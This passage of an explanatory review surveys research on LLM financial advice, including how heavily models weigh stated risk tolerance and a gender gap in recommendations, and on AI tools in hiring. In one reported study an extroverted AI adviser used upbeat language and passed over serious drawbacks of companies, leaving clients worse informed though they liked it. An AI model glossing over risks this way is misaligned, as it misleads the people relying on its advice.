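FINRA's *2111. Suitability* is one American version of the suitability standard. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees the country's brokerage firms. Under the rule, an adviser must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the particular customer. The facts to consider include age, other investments, financial needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, risk tolerance and liquidity needs (how soon the customer will need cash). Some facts can matter more than others, but an adviser who leaves one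 out must document why it is irrelevant. In June 2020, Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule, replaced this one for advice to retail customers. It sets a higher standard but lists the same client facts.

Ross and Lo divide these facts into willingness to take risk and capacity for it. The 58-year-old client in the opening example was willing to take some risk, but the large tax bill due in two years may have left them without the capacity. Suppose the client has €200,000, owes €80,000 and follows the advice to put 70% into shares and 30% into bonds. If shares fall by 40% before the bill arrives, the client will have €60,000 in bonds and must raise the other €20,000 by selling shares that cost about €33,000.

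### A thousand invented clients

Ross and Lo generated 1,000 client profiles that varied in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, time horizon, education and marital status. Many of these characteristics are correlated among real people. Older clients, for example, tend to have more savings and less time to invest, so it is hard to tell which characteristic influenced the advice. They therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, a method that covers the full range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics almost uncorrelated, so a 30-year-old in their sample was about as likely to be rich as a 70-year-old.

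Each model received a profile and a list of 20 products, from savings accounts and government bonds to share funds, gold and cryptocurrency. It had to choose products, assign them percentages that added up to 100 and explain its choice. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and three sizes of the newer GPT-5.4 (GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4).

The researchers then grouped the products into seven classes and fitted a simpler statistical model to each LLM's answers. This surrogate model uses facts about the client to predict what percentage the LLM will put into a class, such as shares. Unlike the LLM, it shows how much each fact contributes to the prediction, but this helps explain the LLM's choices only if the predictions are accurate. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the surrogate model explained 88% of the variation between clients.

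If *s*ⱼ is fact *j*'s share of the total importance, the feature concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

*FC* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Suppose a profile contains five facts. If risk tolerance has a share of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, the concentration score is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. The score can range from 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, when all five have equal shares, to 1, when a single fact determines everything. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equally important facts that would produce it, which is 5 for a score of 0.2 and about 1.5 for 0.65.

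GPT-4o scored 0.78 for shares, as if it had used 1.3 facts.

### Which facts mattered

The table shows the most important fact for four classes of product, with its share of the predictive weight.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Risk tolerance, 88% | Risk tolerance, 69% | Risk tolerance, 54% | Risk tolerance, 55% |
| Bonds | Risk tolerance, 74% | Risk tolerance, 58% | Risk tolerance, 39% | Risk tolerance, 52% |
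| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance, 82% | Risk tolerance, 37% | Risk tolerance, 23% | Liquid assets, 30% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal, 84% | Education goal, 45% | Education goal, 70% | Education goal, 73% |

Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight in most models. However, in their detailed results for shares and bonds, only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano fall within that range. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini relied on it less, at 39–55%. GPT-5.4 also gave more weight to age and time horizon than the other models. Income mattered little in most models.

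The last row shows that high concentration can be appropriate. The product list included an American savings plan for college fees, and whether a client should get one depends largely on whether they want to pay for someone's education. Concentration is a problem only when it leaves out facts that should change the decision.

The researchers also ran every profile with web search, which they made compulsory because the models almost never used it when it was optional. With search, all four models spread the money across more investments, though GPT-5.4 did so only slightly. Search also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more alike. The researchers measured similarity by comparing each pair of clients' portfolios product by product, adding up the smaller percentages and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If one client has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds and another has the reverse, their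 similarity is (40 + 40)/(60 + 60), or 0.67. The average rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.33 to 0.42 for Nano, but stayed at 0.26 for GPT-4o. Ross and Lo suspect that searching led the newer models to the same current products.

Search made GPT-4o less dependent on a single fact about the client when recommending cash and tax-advantaged accounts. Its effect on recommendations for shares is unclear because the paper reports two incompatible results: a 16% rise in concentration and a fall in risk tolerance's weight from 88% to 81%.

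### Why one letter reveals so little

The letter to the 58-year-old can mention the tax bill even if the model would have recommended the same portfolio without it. A compliance officer who reads only the letter can't tell whether the bill affected the recommendation.

Better explanations can make the problem harder to notice. Ross and Lo had two LLMs from other companies compare the reasons that each model gave with and without web search for 100 clients. Search made GPT-5.4's portfolios more alike, but the judges usually preferred the reasons it wrote with search, which had more concrete detail and more about current interest rates. They rated these reasons as at least as relevant to the client's profile in 97% of comparisons.

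An adviser can test whether a recommendation depends on a fact about the client by changing that fact and asking again. The tax bill affected the recommendation if, for example, the model moves €80,000 out of shares when the bill is included, and played no part if removing it leaves the portfolio unchanged. Answers vary from run to run, so the adviser needs to ask several times with each version of the profile. The test takes a few minutes and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

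### What the concentration score can't settle

Nobody knows the correct portfolio for each of the 1,000 clients, so the test can't show how many received bad advice. Ross and Lo accept this, but argue that the correct portfolios, whatever they are, shouldn't depend almost entirely on one fact about the client.

Financial theory supports them only in part. In the simplest textbook model, the best proportion of savings to hold in shares is

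*π* / (*Aσ*²)

where *π* is the expected extra return on shares over safe investments, *σ* is the standard deviation of share returns and *A* is the client's aversion to risk. With an extra return of 4% and a standard deviation of 20%, this comes to 1/*A*. A client with *A* = 2 should hold 50% in shares and one with *A* = 4 should hold 25%, whatever their age or wealth. An LLM that followed this formula would show extreme heuristic collapse.

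Age matters once the theory includes future wages, which are usually safer than shares. Suppose two clients with *A* = 2 each have $400,000 in savings and future wages combined, so each should have $200,000 in shares. The younger client has savings of $100,000 and should put all of them into shares, while the older client has savings of $300,000 and should put in two thirds. The theory therefore gives a good reason to weigh risk tolerance heavily, but not to ignore how long a client will keep working.

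A low score doesn't prove that advice is good either. A model that gave equal weight to five facts but recommended more shares to people with large tax bills would score a perfect 0.2. The score also depends on the sample. Ross and Lo divided their clients evenly between four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. At a firm where nearly every client chooses "moderate", risk tolerance would explain much less of the variation, even if the model worked the same way.

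### Changing only the risk answer

Newer models still respond strongly to stated risk tolerance. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the profiles of 800 real American households that had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. In the survey these households came from, 41% of people chose a different answer the second time.

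The researchers changed only that answer. The recommended percentage in shares moved by 10 to 16 points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people may really have become more cautious after the 2008 crash, but the swings were about as large in a second sample of people who had answered twice within six months, with no crisis in between.

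In another test, the researchers gave each of 100 clients every possible answer on a scale from 0 to 10. When the answer was 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any client, regardless of age, wealth or time horizon. When the answer was 10, the models did take age into account, recommending about 85% in shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those 60 or over.

Warning the models that people's answers about risk are unreliable reduced the swings for most of them, but it also raised the recommended percentage in shares from 4% to 22% for clients who had refused all risk. Asking the client worked better. In a scripted test with 200 households, a client gave an answer one level away from a previous one, and the adviser asked whether the change was intended. When the client had chosen the new answer by mistake, the question cut the resulting swing from 33.5 points to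 1.9. The models still acted on changes that the client confirmed. Real clients may give less helpful replies than the scripted ones.

### Clients who couldn't tell the difference

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with an AI adviser in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people at a university in late 2024 and analysed the results of 60. The adviser was Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that is now far behind the best models.

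Each participant played an investor from a written description, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. The LLM adviser interviewed the participant about these preferences and then discussed four companies, one at a time. Participants ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in them, and rated the adviser from 1 to 7 on seven statements. They then repeated the exercise with a second adviser. In one group, 29 people compared a generic adviser with a personalised one, which received the results of the interview. In the other group, 31 people compared two personalised advisers, one told to be extroverted and the other told to be conscientious.

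A financial expert had scored how well each company fitted each investor. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the participant's ranking matched the expert's. For four companies without ties, this is 1 − *D*/10, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Swapping the top two companies gives 0.8, reversing the whole order gives −1, and random rankings average zero.

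| Adviser | Agreement with the expert | Understands my needs | Content to rely on it | Willing to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.11 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Participants felt equally well understood by the generic and the personalised adviser. The only rating that clearly differed was whether the adviser provided the necessary financial knowledge. This is understandable, because both advisers interviewed participants first, and participants could not see that the generic one then ignored their answers.

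Personalisation clearly improved decisions only when the interview had captured more than half of the investor's preferences. Agreement with the expert was 0.48 in those cases and −0.23 when the interview had failed. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the LLM steered people towards the wrong companies after failed interviews. But some participants confused basic terms, such as growth and value stocks, and this could instead have caused both the failed interviews and the poor rankings. The experiment had no group without an adviser, so it can't show whether these people would have done better alone.

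Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although their rankings were worse after talking to it. It used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, whereas the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced view. People were significantly more content to rely on the extroverted adviser only when both interviews had gone well (5.2 against 4.7), and the difference across the whole group could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't report whether the difference in ranking quality is statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that client ratings were a poor guide to the quality of the advice. A firm that chose its AI adviser by customer satisfaction might have picked the extroverted one.

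### A lifetime of following GPT-5.2

These tests compare an LLM's advice with an ideal, but many people have no adviser at all. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, compared the advice with what people do now. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an LLM and request advice on spending and investing, and used the prompts from 952 of them. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

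The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 until death, at 90 at the latest. For each year of each life, they took a prompt written by someone of similar age, income and employment status and replaced its figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, replied with advice, and a smaller model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew pay rises, job losses and investment returns at random, based on patterns in American data. In one example, a 26-year-old with an after-tax income of $62,223 and $24,380 in savings spent $44,378 and put $5,400 into safe investments and $12,445 into diversified share funds.

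| | Survey participants now | After one round of advice | After following advice every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own any shares | About two thirds | 5–10 points more | Nearly everyone |
| Average percentage of savings in shares | About 30% | About 35% | About 65% |
| Have less than $10,000 | Over 20% in every age group | Fewer in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

According to standard life-cycle theory, people should own a broad range of shares, hold fewer of them later in life and keep savings for emergencies. Following GPT-5.2's advice would move most people towards all three. The model put most of the money into diversified funds, with only small amounts in single companies or cryptocurrency, and reduced the percentage in shares after about age 45. It also recommended a savings rate about 10 percentage points lower when a prompt mentioned financial hardship.

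The gains in the last column of the table depend on people following the advice perfectly for decades, which few would manage. The middle column is a fairer estimate of what one conversation could do, and its gains are much smaller. The study also doesn't measure whether people would follow the advice at all.

### Faults that build up over the years

GPT-5.2 handled job loss badly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised them to cut spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. In the theoretical model, people use their savings to keep spending almost unchanged. GPT-5.2's advice for retirees was also too cautious. Over 98% of its recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb, whereas withdrawals in the theoretical model were almost always higher.

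GPT-5.2 was also weak at rebalancing. It usually advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone, so their portfolios drifted almost one for one with the market. For example, if someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 50%, shares then make up 69% of the portfolio. The owner would have to sell $12,000 of them to get back to 60%. Real investors correct about half of this drift, according to research that Choukhmane and colleagues cite.

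Better prompts helped with some of these problems. The researchers wrote a structured prompt with all of the person's finances, assumptions about taxes and returns, and an instruction to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster, and people spent more of their savings in retirement, but rebalancing did not improve. However, as Choukhmane told MIT Sloan, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is."

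The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so they don't depend on one model.

### The gap between men and women

Simulated people who followed the advice given to women's prompts had 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than those who followed the advice given to men's, a difference of about $60,000. This was mainly because the advice given to women's prompts put less money into shares.

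To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The method is the same as removing the tax bill, except that the added fact arguably shouldn't change the advice. The AI recommended putting 1.50 percentage points less in diversified shares for a woman's prompt labelled female than for a man's prompt labelled male. The content of the prompts accounted for 0.96 points, or about two thirds, and the label for 0.54 points. This split applies to one year's advice and not directly to the $60,000.

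Some of the larger part may reflect what clients wanted, since men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe savings products. A good adviser would still ask whether a client who mentions only savings accounts has ruled out shares or hasn't considered them. The smaller part comes from the model, which gave different advice to people who had written exactly the same thing. When the researchers repeated the test with labels for race, the labels made no clear difference.

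### How human advisers compare

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) are more positive about LLMs' ability to tailor advice in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They asked 32 LLMs for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and concluded that LLMs can generally give suitable advice that takes account of important client characteristics. They found no gender discrimination, and the recommended portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. However, the profiles differed only in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience. A model that ignored age, income and upcoming bills could have done well in this test, so the results don't contradict Ross and Lo's.

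King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares 190 financial advisers with nine LLMs. Each adviser and LLM chose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the LLM set-ups chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. Under the most cautious set-up, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would remove almost all of that advantage, reducing the human figure to £190,300.

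One GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the advisers' overall mix of recommendations. As with the synthetic panels of consumers, a similar overall mix doesn't show that each client got the right portfolio.

This seems to conflict with research cited by Bakshi and colleagues, in which an LLM responded about three times as strongly as human advisers to a client's declared risk tolerance. LLMs may overreact to a stated risk level and underreact to everything else. In the King's study, the adviser had to infer each client's attitude to risk from a description of their wealth, income, experience and way of life.

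Human advisers' recommendations also depend on more than the client's situation. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) found that professionals respond to clients' characteristics broadly as theory recommends, but that their own risk aversion and income also affect their advice. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the King's study, found that advisers who held more shares themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. A client can get a second opinion from an adviser with different habits, but if both advisers use the same LLM, the second opinion may leave out the same facts as the first.

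### A better average and a duty to one client

Suppose 100 households each have $50,000 in a bank account, and an LLM advises all of them to put 60% into a diversified share fund. Ninety won't need the money for decades and will probably end up richer. The other ten need all of it next year for a house deposit or a tax bill. If shares fall by 30% before then, each of those ten will be $9,000 short. The advice still improves most households' finances, and Choukhmane and colleagues' method would count it as an improvement.

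A professional who gave the same advice would have failed ten clients. FINRA's rule requires the adviser to have a reasonable basis for each recommendation to each customer, so the gains of the other ninety are no defence. The adviser can't disclaim this responsibility, and the firm has separate duties to supervise the advice. The rule applies to brokerage firms and their staff, so a household that asks a chatbot directly doesn't get this protection.

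Whether someone relies too much on the LLM therefore depends on the alternative. For a person who keeps everything in cash and can't afford an adviser, following GPT-5.2 may well be better, even though it will sometimes be wrong. A professional has the client's file and can ask about large expenses. The 58-year-old's adviser is overrelying on the LLM if they accept the 70% in shares without asking, because one question would have revealed that €80,000 of the client's money belonged in cash.

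## Recruiters given better and worse AI advice

A financial adviser can improve on an LLM's portfolio by asking the client about upcoming bills. But a recruiter who overrides an AI's advice about a job applicant often knows nothing that the AI doesn't, and there is good evidence that such overrides can make hiring decisions worse.

People usually cite the best-known experiment on the subject as a warning against inattention. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of different quality and concluded that people can make worse decisions with a better AI because they put less effort into checking it. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 article from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, describes the results as "clear and striking", but the results in the paper's own tables are more mixed.

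### Four groups of recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour at their usual rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to invite to an interview. They could invite as many people as they liked, but had to judge them only on mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills whose participants had taken a mathematics test, so every decision had a right answer, unlike most real hiring decisions.

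One randomly chosen group worked without AI. The other three received a recommendation on each applicant. Dell'Acqua accurately told each of these groups how often its tool was right, which was almost always, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time. The 85% tool was the best of the algorithms that about 400 software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and the 75% tool combined two average ones. Neither was an LLM. The third, "perfect" tool gave the right answer.

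Recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications, learning after each one whether they had been right, and only the other 32 counted toward the results. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162. The table shows the results adjusted for differences between the groups.

| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
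| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The confidence-weighted score combines whether each decision was right with how sure the recruiter was of it. A right decision scores from 6, if the recruiter had no confidence in it, to 10, if they were extremely confident. A wrong decision scores between 1 and 5. Recruiters with the 75% tool scored higher than those with the 85% tool, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 5–6% of the time. The share of right decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52).

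The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. They also clicked on slightly more sections of each application, but that difference could be chance. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no AI, so the result is better described as extra effort by recruiters with the 75% tool than as reduced effort by those with the 85% tool.

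Dell'Acqua attributes the result mainly to experienced recruiters. Among recruiters who reported considerable hiring experience, the 75% tool raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% tool by 1.0. Among the others, the gains were 0.4 and 2.5 points. With the perfect tool, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8, presumably because experienced recruiters trusted their own judgement more. But the subgroups were small, and the published standard errors suggest that all of these differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

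The paper also says that recruiters with the 75% tool improved as they learned to work with it, but its tables don't support this. The tool's benefit was 3.3 points in the first half of the task and 3.1 in the second.

### When checking is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua uses a mathematical model to explain why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. Each applicant is either good or bad, and an AI with precision *a* gives each one a signal *s* between 0 and 1. The signal's probability density is *a* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ for good applicants and *a*(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹ for bad ones. If *a* is 1, all signals are equally likely for both groups, so the AI is useless. As *a* rises, good applicants' signals move towards 1 and bad applicants' towards 0.

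A right decision is worth 1 to the reviewer. Checking shows for certain whether the applicant is good but subtracts *C*, leaving 1 − *C*. Following the AI's signal subtracts nothing but risks a mistake. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the reviewer would otherwise be less than 1 − *C* sure of being right. With *C* = 0.2, the reviewer follows the AI when at least 80% sure and checks otherwise.

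If half of all applicants are good, the probability that one with signal *s* is good is

*s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

This reaches 0.8 when

(*s* / (1 − *s*))ᵃ⁻¹ = 4

The reviewer accepts without checking everyone whose signal is above that threshold. A bad applicant gets a signal that high with probability (1 − *s*)ᵃ. The same share of good applicants get a signal low enough for the reviewer to reject them unchecked, so (1 − *s*)ᵃ is also the overall error rate. For *a* = 2, the threshold is 0.8 and the error rate is 0.2², or 4%. For *a* = 3, the threshold is 2/3 and the error rate is (1/3)³, or 3.7%.

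| Precision *a* | AI alone is right | Reviewer checks | Reviewer with AI is right | Reviewer's payoff after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 90% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.2% | Nearly 100% | 1.00 |

A reviewer's accuracy falls and then recovers as the AI improves. A reviewer with a useless AI checks everything and makes no mistakes. When the AI is better but still makes mistakes, the reviewer follows it more often and accepts some of them. A reviewer with a nearly perfect AI hardly ever checks, but the AI is rarely wrong.

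The reviewer behaves rationally throughout. When *a* rises from 1 to 2, accuracy drops by 4 points, so the reviewer loses 0.04 per applicant but gains 0.08 by skipping 40% of the checks. The last column of the table therefore rises even where accuracy falls. The firm may prefer more checking, because it bears most of the cost of a bad hire while the recruiter bears the effort of checking. It can bring the recruiter's interests closer to its own by paying for accuracy, as Dell'Acqua did with the bonus.

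In the model, a better tool can make decisions better or worse, depending on how much effort checking takes. A tool that is right 85% of the time has a precision of about 2.7. With *C* = 0.2, its user would be right 95.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the user of a 75% tool. The 85% tool's user would do 0.6 points worse than the 75% tool's user if *C* were 0.1, and about 2 points better if it were 0.3.

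A bigger problem is the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Under that assumption, a reviewer with an AI can never do worse than the AI alone, and Dell'Acqua proves that distrusting the AI can only improve accuracy. He acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification. But in his experiment, recruiters who relied entirely on their own judgement were right only 72.3% of the time, less often than either imperfect tool.

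### Were the recruiters too attentive?

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. He calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% tool and 74.4% with the 85% tool. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% tool would have been right about 85% of the time. He thinks the recruiters intervened too much, and that firms should remove them from simple prediction tasks like this one.

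His figures match the paper's tables. The group without AI was right in 72.3% of cases, and the estimated gains were 3.1 percentage points for the 75% tool and 2.1 for the 85% tool, which gives 75.4% and 74.4%. Adjusting further for experience and for accuracy in the first four practice rounds changes these only to 75.7% and 74.6%. The results for the perfect tool also support his argument. Its users knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overrode it in 15% of cases and were wrong nearly every time they did.

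The paper doesn't report how often recruiters overrode right and wrong advice, but its averages for accuracy and for following the advice are enough to work out both rates.

| Per 100 applications | 75% tool | 85% tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that recruiters overrode | 23.7 of 25 | 7.8 of 15 |
| Right recommendations that recruiters overrode | 23.3 of 75 | 18.4 of 85 |
| Right decisions | 75.4 | 74.4 |

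Recruiters whose AI tool was 85% accurate corrected about half of its mistakes, but they changed more than twice as many right recommendations to wrong ones. They were 2.4 times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. To match the tool's accuracy, they would have needed to be 5.7 times as likely.

The figures for the 75% tool are hard to believe. They imply that recruiters caught 95% of its errors, although recruiters without AI got more than a quarter of the applications wrong. Recruiters who saw the tool's recommendations agreed with them only 53% of the time, but recruiters who never saw them would have agreed about 61% of the time, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to the tool's. Those who saw the recommendations may have deliberately disagreed with a tool they knew to be weak, or the paper's measure of following the advice may not be simple agreement.

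Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the 85% tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the 75% tool had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The descriptions also differed in how pleased the firm was with the candidates selected. Collins also suspects that these phrases caused more of the difference between the two groups than the percentages did. If so, a firm could keep its better tool and describe it more cautiously. The practice rounds can't have taught recruiters much about the difference in accuracy, because in the eight rounds with AI they would have seen an average of 2 mistakes from the 75% tool and 1.2 from the 85% tool.

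Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would recur in a new experiment, because the descriptions were so similar and the result was only just significant. He is more optimistic that the difference in time would. The published figures are compatible with the 75% tool's users being anywhere from about 2 points less accurate than the 85% tool's users to about 4 points more accurate.

The tables therefore support Dell'Acqua about time and Collins about decisions. They show recruiters with high-quality AI doing about 2 points better than those with none, though that gain could be chance. This doesn't support the stronger version of the story that Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which the recruiters with high-quality AI did worse. Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the 85% tool more often lowered recruiters' confidence-weighted scores, but this assumes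 that the whole difference between the two groups came from how often they followed the advice. Following the tool every time would have produced more right decisions than any group of recruiters made, except the one with perfect advice.

Collins's recommendation to remove the recruiters suits this task better than it suits most hiring. The recruiters had to judge a single ability from a few facts, and the employer knew how accurate the tool was. In ordinary hiring, a recruiter may have information that the tool lacks, such as why the last person left, and a firm seldom has the test scores it would need to check whether its tool is right 85% of the time.

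### Managers who overruled a job test

Managers in real firms do have extra information, since they can interview applicants and read their résumés. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied whether managers use that information well. Their data came from a company that sold a job test to 15 firms hiring for the same kind of simple service work, comparable to data entry or answering calls. Applicants completed an online questionnaire on their skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

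The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. Half left within about 99 days, after the firms had paid for weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. They estimate that the test increased the time workers stayed by just over 25%. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, gives a figure of about 15%.

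The researchers then looked at what happened when managers went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the most the manager could have made. Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants compete for four jobs. A manager who hires three greens and a yellow makes seven exceptions, one for each green passed over. The maximum is 60, from hiring four reds, so the rate is 7/60, or 12%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

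Compared with others at the same location, a manager who overruled the test at a rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. This suggests that managers did not reserve exceptions for cases where they knew something important about an applicant, which should have led to better hires. The test also helped less at locations where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened employment by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at one whose rate was a standard deviation higher.

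The researchers checked whether managers had good reasons for their exceptions that these averages don't show. To see whether the green applicants managers passed over were unusually weak, they followed applicants whom a manager rejected at first and hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red did. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be chance. The researchers also looked at whether managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better work. They could measure output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions had hired more productive people.

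This evidence comes from real jobs, but it is less direct than an experiment because the researchers didn't randomly decide which managers could overrule the test. They also couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants who were hired after every green applicant had turned the job down. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The result doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues warn that some managers may have valuable information and that strict limits could demoralise them. Managers may add more in skilled jobs, or where they work with the people they hire, which these managers generally didn't.

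### An interview report instead of a verdict

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment received a recommendation but no new facts about the applicant. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; previously titled *Better Together*) tested an AI that gives recruiters more information. The AI, built by the recruitment platform micro1, interviews applicants for 30–40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and sets a short coding task. The recruiter then receives an overall score and a rating for each skill, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

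In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw only the résumé and a score for how well it matched the job, while recruiters for the other also saw the interview report. Both sets of recruiters chose finalists. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from.

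The second experiment tested the whole process. The researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job to ordinary screening or to a process that began with an invitation to the AI interview. Recruiters picked 35 finalists from each group.

| | Finalists | Passed, chosen without reports | Passed, chosen with reports | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 140 | 29% | 46% | 17.5 points (8.5) |
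| Second experiment | 70 | 34% | 54% | 20 points (11.8) |

These rates count finalists who missed the interview as failures. In the second experiment, the difference is 19 people passing instead of 12, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the finalists' résumé scores and other characteristics makes the estimates larger and more certain, but with so few finalists, the true benefit could be much smaller than 20 points.

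An interview report gives a recruiter information to reason with. Suppose two applicants have the same résumé score and both list React, a common programming tool. A bare recommendation to interview the first applicant doesn't explain what is wrong with the second, so a recruiter who disagrees can only weigh their own impression against the tool's general record. If the report shows that the second applicant couldn't answer any questions about React, the recruiter learns something the résumé didn't show, and can reasonably ignore it if the job doesn't require React.

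About 21% of the applicants who completed the interview in the second experiment listed at least one required skill in which the AI rated them "Not Familiar". An independent programmer reviewed 60 of the interviews and, in 96% of 180 ratings, agreed with the AI on whether the applicant had shown any ability. In the first experiment, recruiters who had the reports chose finalists with lower résumé scores but higher skill ratings.

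However, the recruiters may still have treated the report as a verdict. In the second experiment, they also saw whether each applicant had passed the AI interview, and they concentrated on those who had. The researchers didn't test a shortlist chosen by the AI alone, so it's unclear whether the recruiters' judgement improved on the AI's ratings. If it didn't, the experiments support following the AI rather than combining it with human judgement.

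There are other reasons for caution. Two of the researchers work at micro1, which sells the system. Each recruiter in the first experiment saw only one type of application, so differences between recruiters could account for some of the gap. Both experiments involved junior technical jobs, where Aka and colleagues expect the benefit to be greatest because résumés contain less useful information. Candidates who pass a final interview also may not do the job well.

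The AI interview also put off many applicants. Only a quarter of those invited in the second experiment completed it, and recruiters rarely considered the rest. The researchers estimate that the process saved recruiters 78 hours and took up about 4,170 hours of applicants' time.

### Interviews that lead to real jobs

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a larger experiment that followed applicants into work. It covered about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a recruiter or with a voice AI, while a third group could choose. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

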